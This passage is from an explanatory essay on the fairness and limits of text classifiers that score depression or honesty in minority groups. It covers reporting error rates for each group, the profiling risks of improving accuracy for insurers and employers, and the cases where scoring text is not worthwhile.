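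The report should also give false alarms for each group and state which error rates the university chose to equalise, since it can't equalise all of them when depression rates differ between groups. The university can make the results more convincing by publishing the finished model and its expected accuracy before collecting the test essays, as the L-BAM paper recommends.

### The argument about profiling

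One argument against improving these measures for minorities at all is that a classifier that can't detect Tamil speakers' distress is of little use to an insurer, employer or police force that wants to single them out. Making it more accurate would remove that protection. The improvement also requires a new collection of private essays and health records from the minority, which somebody could leak or misuse.

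In the earlier example, raising recall from .13 to .53 would let a counselling service find 40 more depressed people per 1,000 if 10 percent are depressed. The same improvement would let an insurer that refuses depressed applicants identify those 40 people and turn them away.

Organisations use inaccurate measures on minorities. A recruiter whose model has never been tested in Nigeria still uses it to score cover letters from Nigerian applicants. The applicants suffer from errors they can't prove, because proof would require data that nobody collected. Poor accuracy doesn't reliably protect people, since a classifier that misses most depressed people can still harm the few it flags.

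Each argument is right about some uses. People in the minority have good reason to want an accurate measure when a correct score helps them, as with a call from a counsellor. But if a correct score would hurt them, as with the insurer, better accuracy only changes which people get hurt, and the use itself is the problem. Researchers can test the measure and publish a group's error rates, which helps its members challenge bad decisions, without releasing the weights of a better model that would make scoring them easier. A licence that forbids uses such as insurance also helps, but it won't stop people who ignore licences.

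### When not to score

The case against scoring text is clearest when a questionnaire would be just as easy to give. If students are willing to write an essay so that the university can estimate their depression, most would probably also answer the nine questions of the PHQ-9, and a classifier trained to imitate that questionnaire can't be more trustworthy than the questionnaire itself. Scoring text makes more sense when the text already exists, the writers have agreed to have it scored, and nobody could realistically question them all.

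The university also shouldn't score individuals from a group it hasn't tested. It can offer those students the questionnaire or an appointment instead, as long as this doesn't leave them with less help than the others. If it has tested the group and the score barely improves on chance, as with the 14 students instead of 10, the result doesn't justify the privacy students lose when their essays are scored.

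The stakes for the person matter as much as the measure's accuracy. A student who gets an unnecessary call can say she is fine, but a job applicant whom a classifier rates as dishonest usually never hears about it and can't correct it. On current evidence, lie detectors are close to chance on new topics and much less accurate across countries, so employers should not score honesty from text in any country.

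Finally, a score is pointless if nobody can act on it. A counselling service with a three-month waiting list would do better to spend the money on another counsellor than on finding more students who may be depressed.
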